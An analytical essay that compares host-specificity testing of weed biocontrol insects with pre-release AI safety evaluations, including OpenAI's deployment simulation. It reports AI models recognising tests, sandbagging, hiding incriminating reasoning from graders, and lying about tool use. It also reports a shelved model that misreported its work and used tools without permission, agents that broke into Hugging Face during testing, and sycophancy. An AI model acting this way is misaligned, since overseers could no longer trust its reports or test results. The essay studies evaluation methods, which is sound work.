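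The weevil's preference for musk thistle had not changed after more than 28 generations in North America, which counts against the possible explanation that it had evolved a taste for native thistles. *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk* (Arnett and Louda, 2002) repeated the original tests with North American weevils. Each of 32 cages held two mating pairs, a branch of musk thistle and a branch of Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%. They also laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle, and their larvae grew larger on it.

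Arnett and Louda suggested a simpler explanation, that weevils spreading into the Nebraska Sand Hills had only native thistles to use because musk thistle does not grow alongside Platte thistle there. A preference for musk thistle protects other plants only where musk thistle is present. Elsewhere, successful control could remove that protection by making musk thistle scarce.

Those who decided to release the weevil accepted a foreseeable risk that it would use some native thistles, at a time when few of the people involved valued those plants much. The separate forecast that the damage would be minor was wrong. Testing native thistles without musk thistle present might have corrected it. In August 2000, the US Department of Agriculture removed the weevil from its list of insects approved in advance for movement between states. It is still approved in Canada, according to iBiocontrol's *musk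 thistle head weevil Rhinocyllus conicus*.

A related weevil, *Larinus planus*, is a clearer example of a failed forecast, because researchers did test it on native thistles. After it reached the United States by accident, researchers assessed it for use against Canada thistle in a 1990 study. Females laid eggs on two native species, including wavyleaf thistle, and larvae developed, but no adults emerged. The researchers concluded that the weevil was unlikely to form significant populations on native thistles, and agencies spread it to several western states. In Colorado, it later destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing flower heads of Tracy's thistle, a variety of wavyleaf thistle. Louda and colleagues report no sign of the weevil on nearby Canada thistle.

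Hinz and colleagues class attacks by both weevils as predictable because tests had indicated that the insects could use native thistles. But in 21 of the 70 predictable cases in the global count, nobody had foreseen the extent of the attack, and 19 of those 21 involved three thistle weevils in North America. If a correct prediction must also get the extent right, the success rate falls from 95% (70 of 74 cases) to 66% (49 of 74).

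### Effects that host tests miss

A test can also identify an insect's diet correctly, but people may still release the insect without considering where it will spread. The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* feeds on almost all prickly pears, and it controlled introduced ones in Australia without known harm to other plants. In 1957, people released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis to control native prickly pears that had become weedy. By 1989 it had reached Florida, either by natural spread or through the plant trade, and it now attacks native cacti there, including a critically endangered species.

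Cage tests can also make a safe insect look dangerous. Three leaf beetles proposed for release in South Africa developed on aubergine and several native plants in the laboratory. Officials released them partly because field records from the beetles' native range showed no sign that they were pests of aubergine. One of the beetles, which a regulator relying on the cage results would have rejected, now does heavy damage to its target weed. Hinz and colleagues found only one report of it attacking aubergines, in a private plot.

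Host tests do not measure indirect effects either. An abundant new insect can feed local predators and parasites, which may then multiply and attack native insects. Hinz and colleagues left such effects out of their review because researchers had documented so few. New Zealand now gives low priority to insects with close native relatives that feed in a similar way, because the two are likely to share enemies. Insects can also carry microbes. The broom psyllid, a sap-sucking insect released in New Zealand in 1993, carries a bacterium that was then unknown to science, and researchers are concerned that the bacterium could spread to other plants.

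Follow-up after release is uneven, and many records of attack come from chance observations. Researchers have probably searched most thoroughly in New Zealand, where eight of the 50 species released (16%) are known to attack non-target plants. But they have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and the eight are 24% of those. The worldwide figure of 13% is therefore probably too low, although Hinz and colleagues believe botanists in the most active countries would have noticed major damage.

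Evidence on the benefits is weak too. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review of more than 425 papers, most of them too poorly designed to show whether the insects had slowed the growth of weed populations. *Successes We May Not Have Had* recommends that release permits require formal monitoring of both the weed and the non-target plants.

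## AI evaluations compared with what happened after release

After releasing an insect, researchers can look for it on the plants they tested beforehand. AI developers are in a better position to check their predictions, because they can inspect records of what a released model did in users' conversations. But few have published a comparison of those records with their earlier tests, and only OpenAI seems to have done so in detail.

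The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice, which it calls the "evaluation gap". The report reviewed research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts.

### Why tests and real use differ

One reason they give is that many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice exam, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut that would be useless in practice, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. In some experiments, models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is called sandbagging.

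Even a sound test may leave out what matters to users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study of warm models did not look at real use, so it shows that benchmarks can miss a fault but not how often users would run into it.

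Testers also cannot foresee everything users will try. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Harm also depends on who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from three leading models. An AI judge rated each answer on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile a health or finance professional had written. For highly vulnerable people, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The gap narrowed but did not close when the questions included details that real users said they would probably mention. The size of the drop is uncertain because the team did not check the judge against human experts on a large scale and nobody acted on the advice.

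An evaluator also needs to know how often users raise a subject. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates how often a harm occurs in real use with a simple product:

(1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Suppose a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests in each of two test categories. If the first kind of request appears in one in 1,000 real conversations and the second in one in a million, the model will comply about 10 times per million conversations in the first category and 0.01 times in the second, a thousandfold difference despite identical test scores. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, which may be wrong.

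### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Researchers at OpenAI avoided the assumption by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
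2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grading procedure. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

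An AI grader labelled the replies, so the measured rates depend on its accuracy. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, even if neither is exactly right. The sample also leaves out business accounts, developers' applications, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who have not let OpenAI use their data. The results therefore apply only to some ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

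The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these in launch decisions, and they cover nine of the 20 categories. The second, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. It requires no testing of the new model, much as a plant's history elsewhere predicts weediness without a study of its traits.

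### Forecasting whether a behaviour becomes more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model first needs to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will rise or fall. To predict this, the team compared simulated rates for the old and new models. They did this for the nine categories with challenging prompts across three launches, making 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
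|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation has an advantage only for large changes, which matter most for a release decision. Williams and colleagues found that, for large changes across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

The challenging prompts did badly partly because of one category. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change at any of the three launches, and the team counted each prediction as wrong. Without extremism, the challenging prompts correctly predicted seven of ten large changes, and the simulation predicted nine. The three misses are still failures, because extremist content rose and fell in users' conversations while the test score stayed at zero.

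Eight of the 13 large changes were increases, so always predicting an increase would have been right 62% of the time, more often than predictions based on the challenging prompts were. Thirteen comparisons from three launches are also too few to estimate the simulation's accuracy precisely.

### Forecasting how often it will happen

The simulation also predicts how often each behaviour will occur. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7.

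Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But rates in GPT-5.4's real conversations ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so anyone who knew which behaviours were common would get a high correlation. Comparing the forecasts with the previous-rate baseline is a harder test, because that baseline already reflects which behaviours were common.

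For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. It was more accurate than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. The table shows four categories in which the simulation was closer, then four in which the previous rate was closer. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Observed rate |
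|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor, an increase that a developer relying on the predecessor's rate would have missed. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often, but the rate rose.

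The average result depends heavily on two behaviours, fabricating facts and lying about tools. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true, which gives most weight to common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead overall, while its deficit would have been two and a half times as large if lying about tools had been left out instead.

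The simulation came closer to the real rate than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The simulation therefore looks better for predicting large changes, but a developer learns which changes are large only after release.

A developer could instead trust the simulation whenever its forecast differs from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The published figures for GPT-5.4 include eight such forecasts. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in four cases and the previous rate was closer in the other four, so for this one launch the rule would have done no better than choosing at random.

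### The largest error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The team traced such errors by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own deployment. The conversations and the model matched real use, so any difference in the results had to come from the simulated environment. The rest of the forecast error came from using conversations that people had with the older model.

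Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and real use. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses. They have since corrected this.

A developer can check for this kind of error before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations. If the simulated rate of calculator hacking is far below the rate users already see, the forecast for the next model deserves little trust.

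The previous rate also changes over time. In a typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of this variation came from users. Still, Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks instead of the model's whole time in use.

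### When the team fixed its forecasts

A forecast is more convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning the team filed them publicly in advance. In the paper's more careful account, the team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

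The researchers found two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. One had made the challenging prompts look less accurate than they were. The other, a typing error, gave the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made the previous-rate baseline look worse. Correcting both made the simulation look less good.

The table gives the p-value for the simulation's advantage at each stage. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an advantage that large.

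| Version | Timing | Against the previous rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | After release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | Outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that Williams and colleagues completed before release were not significantly better than either baseline. The corrected result against challenging prompts has a p-value just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but they say it should not count as confirmation. They also made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released.

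Hindsight is a smaller problem here than in tests of the WRA, because a replay depends less on personal judgement. Researchers can still adjust a simulation until it fits past outcomes, so the best evidence will come from forecasts that a developer publishes before a launch and does not revise.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a misleadingly low rate of misbehaviour in evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

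| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning refers to how people oversee or grade it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The traditional tests included exam questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. Most were easy to identify as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The 5.4% of real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

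Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. The model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, and their rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

The figure of nearly 100% shows that a model can recognise a test when asked to, but not that it thought about being tested during the test or changed its behaviour as a result. Recognition may hardly matter in a mathematics exam. It is more worrying in the alignment tests, where the model's reasoning referred to oversight or grading in 62–76% of runs.

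The problem has affected later models too. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes a warning from Apollo, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not consider its low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence of either good or bad alignment. OpenAI added in a September 2026 revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

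Deployment simulation reduces this problem, but its grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If a model learned to hide its intentions, the grader would miss the same behaviour before and after release. The forecast would then match the measured rate, but both would be too low.

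### Failures too rare to sample

Replaying more conversations reveals rarer failures, but only up to a point. Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one conversation out of every 10 million, and a developer simulates a million. The chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

So the developer has about a 10% chance of finding the problem. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, along with the number of failures per day in a hypothetical service with 100 million daily conversations.

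| True failure rate | Chance of at least one case in a million conversations | Failures per day in the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 1 |

The developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure. If a million conversations contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. In the invented service, that rate would still allow up to 300 failures a day.

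OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. The team's automated search found no new kind in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the team concluded that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. That conclusion assumes the search never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. The main evidence for this assumption is that the search found one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, when the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's launch in hindsight.

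Evaluators can find rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. If a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, and only in the 1% that concern computer security, its rate in those conversations is 1 in 100,000. A million security conversations would then contain about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the rate for all conversations.

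Taking a larger sample of conversations on one subject works only if the developer knows where failures are likely to be. A larger sample of security conversations will miss every failure that occurs in conversations about medicine. Most of the unpredicted attacks by biological control insects were on plants that nobody had tested, so repeating the tests on other plants would not have revealed them. Williams and colleagues also warn that a new model may create risks that no old conversation would expose, for example because it can use tools that its predecessor lacked. They therefore recommend keeping the adversarial tests, which look for severe failures directly, alongside the simulation.

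### Agents and outside evaluators

Simulation is harder for agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests to other systems. An unreleased model that acted on live systems during a test could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A third model saw one real and one simulated ending to each task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the model that simulated the responses more information, including the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

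Realistic tool responses do not guarantee accurate forecasts. The team also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This tested the simulated tools but not whether the method can forecast a new model's behaviour, because the same model produced both sets of results.

OpenAI has since used the approach before a launch. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two models' flag rates on real coding tasks after release would show whether the improvement carried over.

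People outside a company have no access to its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead by replaying about 100,000 from WildChat, a collection that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

The public conversations were less useful but still informative. In the main study, the average forecast based on them was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time. Forecasts were again less accurate for agents. In six categories closely tied to agents' work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains little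 of what leads agents to misbehave.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, the two rankings were nearly identical. But this agreement is not evidence that either test predicts harm, just as two assessors giving a plant the same score is not evidence that the score is accurate. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the severe risks that Petri was built to find.

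### Three cases

No published study seems to compare evaluation scores with recorded incidents across many models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unresolved problems at every stage of managing AI risk, including estimating the likelihood of harm and deciding whether to deploy. Outside OpenAI's simulations, the evidence is mostly individual cases. These cases can show how a test went wrong, but not how often tests go wrong, because the cases became known for being unusual.

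In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before the release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran its standard tests of ability, behaviour and safety, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The test scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good, and it went ahead with the release even though some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

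OpenAI completed the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

The trial with users is the most instructive part because real people used the model as they normally would. Like deployment simulation, it avoided artificial test questions, but it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI thinks that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem. If so, the trial favoured the same fault as the training. A representative sample is therefore not enough unless someone also measures the harmful behaviour. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its tests and said it would give more weight to experts' doubts.

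OpenAI acted on a warning when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*The Wall Street Journal*) that the model was more capable than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks alone but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

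OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to release safely. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision to shelve it on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) makes a stronger claim than Jain's, that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

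Nobody knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in general use, which is another case of selective verification. The decision not to release it could have been right even if the model would have caused little trouble. OpenAI can still check the tests behind that decision by looking at the models it did release. If those with worse deception scores also deceived users more often, the tests would deserve more trust.

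During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* attributes the attack to an internal research model and reports that OpenAI promised to reassess how it develops new models. The tests were supposed to help OpenAI judge risks before a release, but the agents harmed an outside organisation during testing. Smith similarly worried that field trials of possible weeds in Australia could themselves start an invasion.

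OpenAI says it has since tightened its controls on training and evaluation. For GPT-6 Astra, these included stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. The model also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes for models that can act on outside systems should therefore count harm from the start of testing, not from release.

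## What carries over to AI evaluation and what does not

The base rate matters as much to an AI evaluator as to a border official, but it is harder to define for AI. A border agency counts species, and it is usually clear whether a species has become a weed. An AI developer can count models, deployments (the products that customers build on a model) or conversations, and the harmful share depends on which it counts.

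### Harm per model, per deployment or per conversation

Suppose that a developer's models produce 500 harmful conversations in a year. The numbers are invented.

| Unit | Total | With at least one harmful conversation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Deployments | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 500 | 1 in 2 million |

All three rows describe the same 500 conversations, so a developer that wants to look safe can quote the last row and a critic can quote the first.

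The per-model figure mostly reflects how much people use the models. At one harmful conversation in 2 million, a model that handles 200 million conversations will almost certainly produce at least one, so nearly every popular model would count as harmful. Evaluators therefore have to state a rate, or a number of cases, above which a release counts as harmful, rather than use the yes-or-no label from weed screening. They also have to forecast the amount of use, which corresponds to propagule pressure.

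The choice of unit also changes what a test result means. A flag that triples the odds of harm, as a WRA flag does, would raise the probability of harm from 80% to 92% per model and from 1% to about 3% per deployment.

Hospitals face the same choice. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three possible denominators for the rate of harm from medical AI: each model output, each decision in which a clinician responds to the model's recommendation, and each patient encounter in which the system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician reads, so the rate per output will look far lower than the rate per encounter. Santoro points out that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible, and that even a well-measured rate can't show that the AI caused the harm, because showing this requires a comparison with patients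 treated without the AI.

### Incidents without a count of uses

Public incident databases cannot provide a base rate on their own, because they record harms but not the number of uses, and they miss many harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that such databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) adds that one product can generate many incidents, and that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. Counts for each developer are even less reliable, because more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to TIME.

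*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a raw count can be. It estimates how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
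| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the estimated rate nearly halved. Only six of the 12 entries in 2025 were individual cases, and the rest were reports of safety tests or general accounts of the problem.

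The estimated rate of 33% is a test result weighted by use. Nobody outside the companies can count harmful replies in real conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published results on "challenging" test conversations and assumed that models did equally badly in ordinary conversations and on other companies' services. If models do better in ordinary conversations than in challenging ones, the true rate is lower.

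Self-driving cars are the main exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and records the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to infer from 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database whether the risk was, for example, rare or rapidly expanding. They compared the results with California's mandatory records. Agreement was 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the incident counts alone gave almost no information about the risk. Experts who read the same incident data did better than the model.

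Smith found a similar gap in Australia's plant import records, but AI companies that host their own models already have the missing number. They could publish how many conversations or tasks of each kind their models handle.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

The WRA accepted none of the 139 serious weeds in Pheloung's test. To see how much that proves, let m be the true miss rate. The chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

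m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Harmful cases, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 139 | 2.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If an AI evaluator's tests had flagged all of ten harmful releases, they could still be missing about one harmful release in four, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. Lowering that bound to 1% would require 299 harmful releases, all of them flagged, and nobody should want that many to happen.

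The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population of interest. Pheloung's 139 weeds do not quite meet the second condition, because he also used them to set the thresholds. Canada's 50 major weeds are a fairer test, and the WRA accepted none of them either, which gives a bound of 5.8%.

AI releases are further from meeting both conditions. Developers train successive models by similar methods on similar data, so a test that catches one model in a family will probably catch the others, and may miss them all if it misses one. If the ten releases came from three families, and the test either caught or missed every model in a family, the evaluator would have only three independent cases and a bound of 63%. The ten releases might also all be chatbots, while the next is an agent that can spend money.

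Replaying a million conversations doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't increase the number of launches. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, all from one launch, and a fault in the simulation could distort many of the 20 forecasts at once. How confident we can be that the method will work for the next model depends on how many launches it has forecast correctly.

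Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much either, because AI test sets can miss whole categories of failure, just as tests in biological control leave some plants untested. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts publicly reported failures of AI agents into 12 categories by the part of the system where they arose. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, covers three of the 12, and adding more tests in those three would leave the other nine untested.

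### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

A plant that is toxic in a glasshouse is also toxic in a field, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Transformer reports that OpenAI conceded in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably not catch the model trying to underperform covertly. Recognising a test and hiding an ability both take skill, so the miss rate could be highest for the most capable models. If so, an accuracy figure based on weaker past models would overstate how well the tests work on stronger ones.

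Models also change faster than plants or insects. The thistle weevil kept the same preferences for more than 28 generations in North America, but a developer can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions within weeks of release, and customers can connect it to new tools. Each change can produce a system that nobody has tested. Weed assessors face a milder version of this problem when breeders produce a new variety of a species that has already passed screening.

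Some users work hard to defeat a model's safeguards and share whatever works, whereas few gardeners try to make a plant escape. A failure that arises by accident once in 10 million conversations could happen thousands of times a day after somebody posts the prompt that triggers it. A forecast based on past conversations depends on people continuing to behave as they did. Deliberate misuse is also hard to track. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either, because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

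Two unrelated garden plants rarely start to spread for the same reason. But thousands of AI products run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can do harm on the same day in every product that uses it.

### Where AI developers have the advantage

An ecologist may wait 50 years to learn whether a plant was a weed, whereas Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour from the seventh to the twenty-first day after its release. A company that launches several models a year could collect more pairs of forecasts and outcomes in a few years than weed researchers could in their careers. It can also rerun an old model on a new test for little money. A two-week measurement window suits failures that show up within a single conversation, but it would miss emotional dependence that builds over a year, much as early counts missed *Mimosa pigra*.

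A company that hosts its model can withdraw it. OpenAI began to remove its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, whereas Australia will probably never be rid of its worst weeds. Withdrawal reduces L, the loss from a harmful release, and so raises the rejection rule's cut-off, B / (B + L). If L is 99 times B, the benefit of a harmless release, the developer should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If prompt withdrawal prevents nine-tenths of the loss, the cut-off rises to about 9%. This adjustment applies only to damage that stops when the model is withdrawn. Withdrawal doesn't recover stolen data or erase instructions that somebody has already copied.

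Hosting also lets a company log what its model does, and border agencies have nothing comparable for plants. But a log records only the model's replies, and much of the harm happens later and elsewhere. Privacy rules and customer contracts can also prevent access to some logs.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. These releases resemble plant introductions much more closely. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

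Even the number of uses is a guess. To estimate how widely people use deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that programmers had given the eight most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and assumed that each star lost half its value every 24 months. Stars measure interest among programmers, and nobody knows how closely that follows the number of deepfakes.

Several lessons from weed screening therefore apply fully to open weights. The loss from a mistake is permanent, so the risk score above which release is rejected should be lower than for a hosted model, and waiting is more valuable. Evaluators should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. A developer can also host the model for a few months first and watch what happens, which is the nearest thing to a field trial, although it will not show what people could do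 with a retrained copy. Releasing the weights adds less danger if equally capable weights are already public.

### Tests meant to rule out a catastrophe

Some evaluators would object that all of this misses the purpose of their work. Many of the most important tests check whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and nobody expects to count such attacks per million conversations. Companies have acted on test results without relying on a forecast of how often attacks would happen. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

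The objection is right about part of the method, because an event that has never happened has no useful base rate. A forecast based only on history would predict no catastrophe and be correct every time until the first one, so we would learn little from comparing other forecasts with it or from counting hits and misses.

The argument about the relative size of harms and benefits is stronger for AI, however. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a harmless release would do good, the rejection rule means holding the model back once the probability of catastrophe reaches one in a million. No test can measure a probability that small, so the developer has to base the decision on safeguards and judgement as well as test results, and should say so.

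The lesson about sample size also carries over, because a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. If 20 novices try a difficult laboratory task with a model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the formula above.

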